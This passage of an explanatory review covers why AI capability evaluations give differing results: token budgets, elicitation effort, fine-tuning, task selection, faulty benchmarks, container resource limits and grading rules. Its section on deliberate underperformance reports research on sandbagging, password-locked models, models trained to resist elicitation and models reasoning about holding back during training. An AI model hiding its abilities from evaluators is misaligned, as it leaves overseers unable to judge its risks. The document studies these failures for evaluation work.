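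Splitting the budget helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where an agent loses little work by restarting. On the other three, an agent has to explore files, run programs or test calculations, and it loses that work when it restarts. Ten short attempts beat one long attempt on these three only near the largest budgets tested, when each short attempt had enough tokens to make real progress. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, one long attempt was better on FrontierMath even at the largest budget.

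*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long attempts with repeated sampling over a wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of a batch of independent samples has ten-to-one odds of beating the best of a batch one-tenth the size. Across four benchmarks and four agent systems, long attempts kept improving throughout the range, but beyond a certain point they gained no faster than repeated sampling. An agent may therefore do best by working on one attempt until progress slows and then starting again.

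The ten-attempt scores also assume that someone will always pick out a correct answer if there is one. That is realistic for a proof that a computer can check. A patient with ten different answers to a medical question would have no such check, so HealthBench's 78% is weak evidence of how good an answer that patient would get.

### Newer models and larger budgets

Testing with a small token budget can understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's. Suppose an older model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 35% with 10 million, while a newer one scores 35% and 50%. The newer model's lead is 5 points with the smaller budget and 15 points with the larger one.

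McFadyen and colleagues found that once newer models had begun to solve tasks, they gained more from each increase in tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the shorter hacking challenges. They found no clear pattern on the other benchmarks. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis (which excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task), and they solved them more consistently on five. On three of the six, the additional tasks were mostly harder ones, which often take more tokens.

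However, newer models used fewer tokens to solve tasks on four of the six benchmarks, which should make a small budget less restrictive. These trends are tentative because the main experiment had only six models. AISI also says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

The budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate for its shorter hacking challenges. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Two teams testing the same models on the same tasks could therefore publish quite different forecasts if they used different budgets.

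The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks to this suite since May 2026, when it gave the length of the longest as 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, so a bigger budget could add little to their scores on those tasks.

### Choosing a budget

The right budget depends on which users the evaluation is meant to represent. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and can't check the reply gets one attempt and no feedback, so an evaluation of that use should count only the first answer. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can let an agent keep trying until the tests pass, so allowing several submissions with feedback is more realistic. Even then, a benchmark's hidden tests may be more reliable than the programmer's own.

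A well-funded attacker could afford long runs and many restarts, and can often see whether an exploit has worked. Large budgets, feedback and pass@k are therefore suitable for testing what such an attacker could do with a model, although a failed attack on a real network might alert its owner and spoil the next attempt. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, because results at small budgets show what people with little money could do.

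Large token budgets are not necessarily expensive for a single user. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a 50-million-token limit, and never more than $60. An attacker may need only one successful run, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several repeats of each.

Irregular suggests judging whether a task is worth automating by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the agent starts to succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. That works for estimating what a task costs, but it can miss some of a model's ability. If $10 attempts succeed 20% of the time and $20 attempts succeed 30% of the time, the cost per success is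 $50 with the smaller budget and about $67 with the larger one. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should still want to know that the model succeeds 30% of the time with the larger budget.

Readers often cannot tell which budget a team chose. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of results for the seven benchmarks, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit, 34 did not say how many attempts the model made at each task, and 28 did not say how many answers it could submit.

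## How much work goes into eliciting the model

An evaluator can raise a token budget by changing one number. Fixing an agent's failures takes more work, because somebody has to read its trajectories, find out what went wrong, change the prompt or the tools, and run the tasks again. Two teams with the same scaffold and budget can get different scores because one had a week with the model and the other had three months, or because only one had permission to train the model further.

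### METR's procedure

In 2024, METR published guidelines for doing this work systematically. They aim to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra elicitation, without the evaluator having to do all of it. The evaluator starts with two sets of tasks: a development set for practice, and a test set of "held-out" tasks that nobody uses until the end. The procedure then has five steps:

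1. Prepare the agent, with at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, access to a command line and some way to manage long records. If there are several versions of the agent, use the strongest.
2. Run the agent on the development tasks, read the failures and sort them by cause.
3. Fix what can be fixed and repeat. The evaluator may stop after dealing with every major cause of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing.
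4. Run the test tasks, correct the kinds of failure that the rules allow and leave the rest.
5. Explain in writing why each imperfect test run fell short, and declare that no known, easy change would improve performance dramatically.

The rules for corrections depend on the type of failure.

| Type | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: has an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks | The software cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix the cause and rerun, repair the run and continue it, or count it as a success |
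| Real: has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development tasks |
| Trade-off: has an easy fix that might cause problems elsewhere | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and accept any failures that remain |

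Spurious failures tend to follow a pattern. For example, if an agent always underestimates how hard its tasks are, the failure is spurious because a reminder or a little training could correct it. By contrast, estimates of a plan's token use that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low are a real failure. METR also expects that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct a spurious failure.

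Suppose an agent solves 8 of 20 test tasks, and the evaluator judges that 5 of the 12 failures were spurious. The uncorrected score is $8/20$, or 40%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to $13/20$, or 65%, but this is optimistic because an agent that gets past one fault may still fail later in the task. If the evaluator instead fixes the faults and reruns those five tasks, and the agent solves three of them, the score is $11/20$, or 55%. A second team might judge only two of the same 12 failures spurious, which would limit its score to 50%.

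METR acknowledges that correcting failures at test time can take a lot of work, and that misclassifying them can bias the estimate in either direction. It called its recommendations informed guesses. When it published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or checked experimentally that the three types of failure behave as described.

METR has since measured how much spurious failures affected one of its own results. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR read many of an earlier checkpoint's failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks, some with ambiguous instructions and others that required something the agent did not have. Excluding these tasks raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR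 warns that this procedure is highly biased because it looked only at failures. Searching for undeserved failures but not undeserved successes will almost always raise the score.

### What METR's work added to GPT-4

Around the time METR wrote the guidelines, it measured how much elicitation improved the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents' scores had levelled off.

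METR found that the base version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks with METR's simplest scaffold. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches it to follow instructions. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had post-trained, solved 30% with the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38% with all of these changes.

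OpenAI's post-training raised performance about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence of diminishing returns, in that it is hard for others to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

That finding may not apply elsewhere, for several reasons. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so the first gain may be overestimated. The gain from METR's own work may be underestimated, because it left many obvious techniques untried and could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered a single kind of training. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have done less to develop those, which would leave evaluators more room to improve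 the model's performance.

The gain also depends on which scaffold a team starts with. Two open-source scaffolds that METR tried with GPT-4 did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest scaffold, so a team that started with either of them would probably have reported a larger improvement. GPT-4 is an old model, but a newer model with extensive post-training can still have a large elicitation gap. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench from a change of scaffold.

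### Days of access

Outside evaluators often have only days or weeks for elicitation. In 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. Neither did better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities. After roughly ten days of access, small changes to the scaffold had produced substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A team with another month might well have reported higher scores. Later that year, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, tested o1 before its release and described their findings as preliminary and a "partial assessment".

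METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, which turned out to be the final one. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report two days later.

The terms of access matter as well as its length. OpenAI let METR read the model's private reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's training. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements, but such information could save an evaluator weeks of searching for something the developer already knows. A team without it could miss a large performance gain and have no reason to suspect so. In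 return, OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Some evaluators can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples or tasks. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b, because anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, specialist training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and few outside evaluators could match that effort.

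The fine-tuning mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The released version scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts. Refusals explain part of that difference, but the training also improved the model's biology skills. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though its training data included examples made for that purpose. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help.

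The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 overall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even after this fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities. An underestimate would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it would not weaken OpenAI's argument that the release added little to the risk from existing open models.

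A model may score higher after fine-tuning because the training brought out an ability it already had, or because the training taught it something new. The difference matters a great deal when an evaluator suspects that a model is hiding what it can do, but hardly at all in a test of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could train a model to sandbag in order to mislead auditors, or a model could sandbag to avoid restrictions on its use. A model that underperformed only on tests would have to recognise them, and METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily tell when it was attempting a METR task.

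Recognising a test does not mean that a model will sandbag. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that it had considered doing so. An automated monitor flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms. In earlier tests, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could miss real ones. METR relied more on how well the model's scores matched the trend from earlier models and the model's own results on other benchmarks. It described its evidence on sandbagging as weak.

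Researchers cannot easily study hidden abilities in ordinary models because nobody knows what is hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities deliberately. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The difference between a model's scores with and without the password measures the hidden ability, so they could check how much of it an elicitation method recovered without the password.

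On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Examples from a weaker model, which were often wrong, recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. This is a problem for evaluators if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of anyone who could write the examples.

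Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers, but it worked less reliably. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution that training could reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than ones locked with a password. In a small experiment, models trained from the start with a password needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

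### Finding hidden abilities against the clock

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could find hidden abilities in a limited time. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and then another 80 when it could fine-tune the models.

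After the first phase, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release, but Cedar was hiding its ability on most of the tests. Prompting had misled the team, because several prompts raised the scores of honest models at least as much as Cedar's. Reading transcripts did not help with Cedar either, because its wrong answers closely imitated those of a real, weaker model.

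Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct solution to a test question revealed that it was sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed on a set of hacking challenges, but the team never trained it on them. Later analysis found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

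Even a 35-point gain is hard to interpret. The password raised Oak's score on the same challenges by only 13 points, so most of the gain cannot have been ability that the first team hid. One honest model also gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond from the same kind of training. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had happened. The results come from a single team working on password-based models, so they do not give a general detection rate.

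### Models trained to resist elicitation

More recent experiments have looked for the limits of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts. In one common method, the model attempts a task several times, and the training signal for attempt $i$ is proportional to

$$r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that attempt and $\bar{r}$ is the average for the group. If every attempt fails, the signal is zero for all of them, and the model learns nothing about how to succeed. A model could therefore keep an ability hidden by never making a successful attempt.

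Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to underperform. One model passed about 65% of the checks on a programming benchmark under normal conditions but about 20% when it saw a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning failed to raise the lower score, though it worked on a version trained less heavily to underperform. Fine-tuning on correct solutions restored the ability in both versions within about 100 training steps. Jang and colleagues note that *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) found fine-tuning generally more effective than prompting on password-locked models.

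Jang and colleagues also tested leading models that had no such training. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about how they were being trained, and did so more often when they found the information themselves than when the prompt supplied it. These tests did not measure whether the models would carry out the strategy through a whole training run, which goes well beyond reasoning about it.

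Fine-tuning may not always work so well. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes models built to report easy-to-find security flaws in code and withhold the harder ones. An evaluator who could find only the easy flaws would see nothing wrong. The strongest of these models kept withholding flaws through ten rounds of questioning by another model and partly resisted further training. But it usually named the flaw in its private reasoning, which the simulated evaluator was not allowed to read. An evaluator with the kind of access METR had in 2025 would have had a better chance of noticing.

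Other researchers are looking for methods that need neither the password nor correct examples. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), writing the beginning of a model's response for it can partly recover a hidden ability. The experiments that tried to recover a hidden ability all used models that researchers had deliberately trained or prompted to underperform. These experiments can show that an elicitation method fails, but a method that works on these models might still fail on a model whose ability is hidden in some other way.

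### Tuning to the test

Too much work on elicitation can make a model look more capable than it is. A team that keeps adjusting an agent until it passes a particular set of tasks may end up with instructions that suit those tasks and little else. Fine-tuning makes this kind of overfitting easier. One test in Taylor and colleagues' experiment was noughts and crosses against a program that always played the same way. After training on a single successful game, most of the models scored close to 100%, because they could repeat the moves they had been shown.

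Held-out tasks limit this problem because adjustments that suit only the practice tasks will not raise the final score. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on school-level, college-level and unclassified hacking challenges, used the separate Cybench set to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Because they chose the stopping point using Cybench, they could not inflate the final score by picking a checkpoint that happened to do well on the professional-level challenges. Taylor and colleagues' second team lacked this protection because it chose the stage of training with the largest gain on the evaluation itself.

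METR recommends that evaluators be wary when an agent scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, especially if it also fails in different ways on the two sets. They can then run a version of the agent with fewer adjustments to see whether the extra ones made it worse on new tasks. Models may also have seen the answers in training. METR advises against excluding a task just because a model did surprisingly well on it, and asks for specific evidence that it had seen the answer, such as long passages copied from a published solution. Otherwise, an evaluator who wanted a low score could discard the model's best results.

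Held-out tasks are less useful if they closely resemble the practice tasks or if the evaluator chose them with the agent in mind. METR had not used its 195 GPT-4 tasks to develop its agents, but it had included some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent solved at least one of them. It thought this might have exaggerated the differences between its agents. METR also suggests in its guidelines having a second team try to beat the first team's score. If the second team makes a large improvement with known techniques, and the improvement carries over to held-out tasks, the first team had not finished eliciting the model.

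## The choice of tasks and the machines they run on

Two teams can draw out a model's abilities equally well and still disagree about its "cyber capability" or "biology capability", because each label covers many different tasks.

Many cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which an agent exploits a planted weakness to find a hidden piece of text. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, the agent has to complete 32 steps. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed about 38% of the time ($0.97^{32}$). Real agents can often retry a failed step, but a long attack still requires much more consistency than a short challenge. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of shorter challenges, but it finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

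Hacking also involves separate skills that may improve at different speeds. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a review of the public evidence on Mythos. The review found a big jump in exploiting security flaws but no clear sign that the model was ahead of the trend in discovering them. A team that tested only discovery could fairly report steady progress and miss the jump that another team found by testing exploitation.

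Programming benchmarks also differ in the languages they cover. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are all in Python, while the public part of SWE-bench Pro covers four languages.

### Written biology questions and a laboratory trial

Most biology evaluations use written questions or computer tasks, which cost little to run and grade. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with the models and 0.167 without. The exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally well.

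Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models also help novices with physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without written protocols or human guidance. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus commonly used in laboratory research.

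Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, who had no access to the models. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with access greatly lowering or greatly raising the completion rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the internet group's much lower actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

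Other results from the trial lean towards a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks (the core three plus two simpler ones) and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that interval is still below the more than threefold gain on written and coding tasks, though the two studies measured different things.

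The participants' records suggest some reasons for the smaller effect. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Novices may also have used the models poorly. Although everyone had four hours of training, 40% of the group given models never uploaded an image for analysis.

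The trial provides little evidence about newer models. Participants worked mostly with models released by June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. A model that got DNA sequences right could help much more, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that already make fewer sequence errors. Better advice might do less to improve a novice's manual skills. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", because stronger tools or more skilled users could change the result. They also did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory, since participants started with a fully equipped one.

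### The range of difficulty

A task set separates models well only if its tasks are neither far too easy nor far too hard for them. Item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use, gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $d$. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

Two models with abilities of 0 and 1 would score 38% and 62% on tasks of difficulty 0.5. They would score 98.2% and 99.3% on much easier tasks (difficulty −4), and 0.7% and 1.8% on much harder ones (difficulty 5). A team that used only the easy tasks or only the hard ones would see a gap of about one percentage point and might well call the models equal.

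METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to an agent's success on tasks of different lengths, and the curve is hard to fit accurately if the agent solves almost every task. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by a METR researcher, says that estimates are becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models come close to solving the whole task suite. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected older models' horizons less.

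The estimate can also depend on a few tasks from one field. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks of two to four hours in the suite METR used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them capture-the-flag challenges. The model solved none of them. *How to game the METR plot* speculates that Anthropic may have been cautious about teaching the model to hack. But with so few tasks, a weakness at hacking could easily look like a weakness at long tasks in general.

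#### Time horizons in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares estimates of models' time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter. Poor tools may explain some of the gap, since the team behind OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

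METR had to estimate human working times for several benchmarks. For some, it had only an overall score, so it assumed how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It calls any single result fairly noisy. But on METR's own suite, this rougher method gave horizons within a factor of two of those from its usual method, so the method alone is unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference. METR gave no horizon for questions about videos, because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

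In early 2026, WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, gave time horizons almost four times as long as METR's. *WeirdML time horizons* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours. But the benchmark's creator lacked the money to time people on the tasks, so he or she asked four language models to predict how long a typical AI researcher would need. Their predictions sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

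WeirdML's creator also guessed the times for three tasks before seeing the models' predictions. These guesses were 3 to 8 times shorter, and scaling all the predictions to match them brings the horizons close to METR's. The fourfold gap could therefore come from poor time estimates rather than from the tasks, so it is much weaker evidence than METR's comparison across fields. The growth rate is more robust, because multiplying every human time by the same factor would not change it. WeirdML's horizons doubled about every five months, roughly as fast as METR's.

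WeirdML gives one hint that the kind of task matters. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when success meant a near-perfect score than when it meant a moderate one, even though the horizon in principle already allows for the extra time a person would need to get the higher score. *WeirdML time horizons* suggests this is because one task may need a clever insight while another needs a lot of routine code. Both could take a person a day, but a model has a much bigger advantage on the routine code. The difference in horizons also relies on the predicted times.

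### Faulty tasks

A team may choose suitable tasks and still get a misleading score because some of the tasks are broken. OpenAI and Epoch AI have audited three widely used benchmarks and found many more errors than evaluators had assumed. The audits' error rates are not directly comparable because the auditors selected tasks for review in different ways.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Selection for close review | Tasks found faulty |
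|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers |
| FrontierMath, version 1 | 350 | AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark, followed by human review | 42% of all problems |

#### SWE-bench Verified

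SWE-bench takes its tasks from real fixes to open-source software. The model is given a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests load a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the fault but calls its function something else fails. In another task, the original repair fixed three faults and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. OpenAI's reviewers found overly specific tests in 35.5% of the 138 tasks they reviewed and tests for unmentioned features in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other problems.

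The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model often failed. Tests that reject good solutions are most likely to turn up among such tasks. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 unaudited tasks could have different faults, such as tests that accept incomplete repairs, which an audit of failures would miss.

A faulty task can favor models that were trained on its solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, but the model's private reasoning included information about the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all been trained on some of the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and stopped reporting scores on it.

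#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither group closely reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the estimate could be too low if the filter that flagged tasks missed many faults.

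Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can add at most 72.6 percentage points to a score, so the top-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks.

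*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports another audit, which covered the whole set and classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, because OpenAI also counts tasks that can be passed too easily.

#### FrontierMath

The number of errors found in a benchmark can depend heavily on how closely auditors look, so a benchmark with no known errors may simply not have been checked thoroughly. Epoch AI, for example, had reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total rose to 42% after human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released that June corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

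The corrections raised scores without changing the models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on the harder Tier 4, both on version 1. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists the same model at 82% and 59% on version 2, but does not list the settings for those runs, so the corrections may not explain the whole increase. But Epoch AI found that scores rose for all models and that their ranking stayed much the same. A reader who compared one model's version 1 score with another's version 2 score could mistake the effect of the corrections for a large gain in mathematical ability.

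For its index of overall capability, Epoch AI adjusts version 1 scores by treating the share of sound problems as the highest possible score. It estimates that 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, so it divides scores on those tiers by 0.57. This raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 50% to 88%, and a similar adjustment raises its Tier 4 score from 38% to 63%. Both adjusted scores are about 5 points higher than the model's version 2 scores. The adjustment is a useful approximation, but it cannot replace running the model on the corrected problems, and Epoch AI uses only the version 2 score when it has both.

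Even two version 1 scores may not be comparable. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025, after more and more models had run out of tokens, but reran only a selection of recent, strong models. In January 2026, it corrected two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the scores of the models affected.

### Memory and processor limits

Two teams can use the same well-designed tasks and still get different scores because their computers differ. This matters most for agents, which install software and run programs as they work. An agent normally works inside a container, a sealed-off part of a larger computer, and the evaluator decides how much memory and processing power the container gets.

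Anthropic found that its scores on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Its report *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that an evaluator sets both how much memory a container is guaranteed and how much it can use before the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure for each task, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed that figure temporarily.

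Suppose the recommended memory for a task is 4 gigabytes and the agent has found the right approach. It installs a program it needs, and the installation briefly takes 4.5 gigabytes of memory. With a hard limit of 4 gigabytes, the system shuts the container down at that moment and the attempt counts as a failure. With a more lenient limit, the container keeps running, memory use falls a few seconds later, and the agent finishes the task.

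Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold under six resource settings, from a hard limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The share of attempts that failed because of the computer system fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

The model's score did not change significantly as the resource limits rose to three times the recommended figures. Most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway, so hard limits stopped few attempts that would have succeeded. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while system failures fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra resources let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. The total gain from the strictest setting to no limit was 6 points, which was statistically significant.

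One task involves fitting a statistical model to data. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of standard Python packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out during installation, before the AI model has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and need far less memory. The memory limit can therefore change which AI model scores higher, depending on the approach each one tries first.

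The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Other Anthropic models also scored higher on Terminal-Bench with more resources, by varying amounts, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because its service slows down when busy, but it has not measured this.

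Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount of memory and the shutdown limit separately, with a gap large enough to allow for brief peaks but not so large that the extra memory makes the tasks easier. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a shutdown limit of three times the recommended figure met both conditions. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 percentage points on agent leaderboards until evaluators report and match these settings.

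## Scoring, cheating and summary figures

Two teams could get identical trajectories from the same agent on the same tasks and still publish different results, because each team has to decide which attempts succeeded and how to combine those decisions into one figure. Researchers can measure the effect of these choices exactly by rescoring a model's saved outputs under a different rule.

### Finding the answer in the reply

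On a multiple-choice test, a script usually searches the model's reply for a pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter, and needs a fallback rule if it finds none. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) compares these rules in the grading code of eight benchmarks that ask questions about images. One benchmark marks the reply wrong, one counts it as "yes", two pick an option at random, and three choose the option whose spelling is closest to the reply. The eighth has a language model look for the answer and uses the closest spelling only if that fails.

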